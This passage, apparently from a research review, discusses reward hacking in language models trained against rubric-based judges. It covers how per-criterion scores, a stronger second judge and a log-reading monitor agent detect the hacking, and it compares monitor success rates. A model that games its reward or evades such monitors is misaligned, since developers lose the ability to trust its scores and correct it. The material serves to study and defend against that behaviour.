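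The rubric studies mostly lacked such a score. In the clinical study, the decline appeared only on criteria held out of training. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy trained without dropout earned 98% of the available training reward, so a breakdown by criterion would have shown few problems. Separate scores can't reveal a fault that no criterion covers or that the judge fails to detect.

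Scores for separate aspects become more informative when a second judge applies the same criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues could see that the medical policy trained without dropout was weakest at taking the user's context into account. According to the stronger judge, it met 31.3% of the criteria for this aspect, compared with 44.0% for the policy trained with 50% dropout. An overall score from that judge would have shown that quality was falling, but not in which aspects.

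Developers can also detect hacking without separate scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs containing the prompts, checklists, answers and total scores, and looks for habits that spread over time. In all six runs with hacking, it placed the start of the hacking within six steps of the range the researchers had calculated. A simpler monitor that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. Regular checks by a stronger judge would also work with an overall reward, but the stronger judge in the Rubric Dropout study cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.
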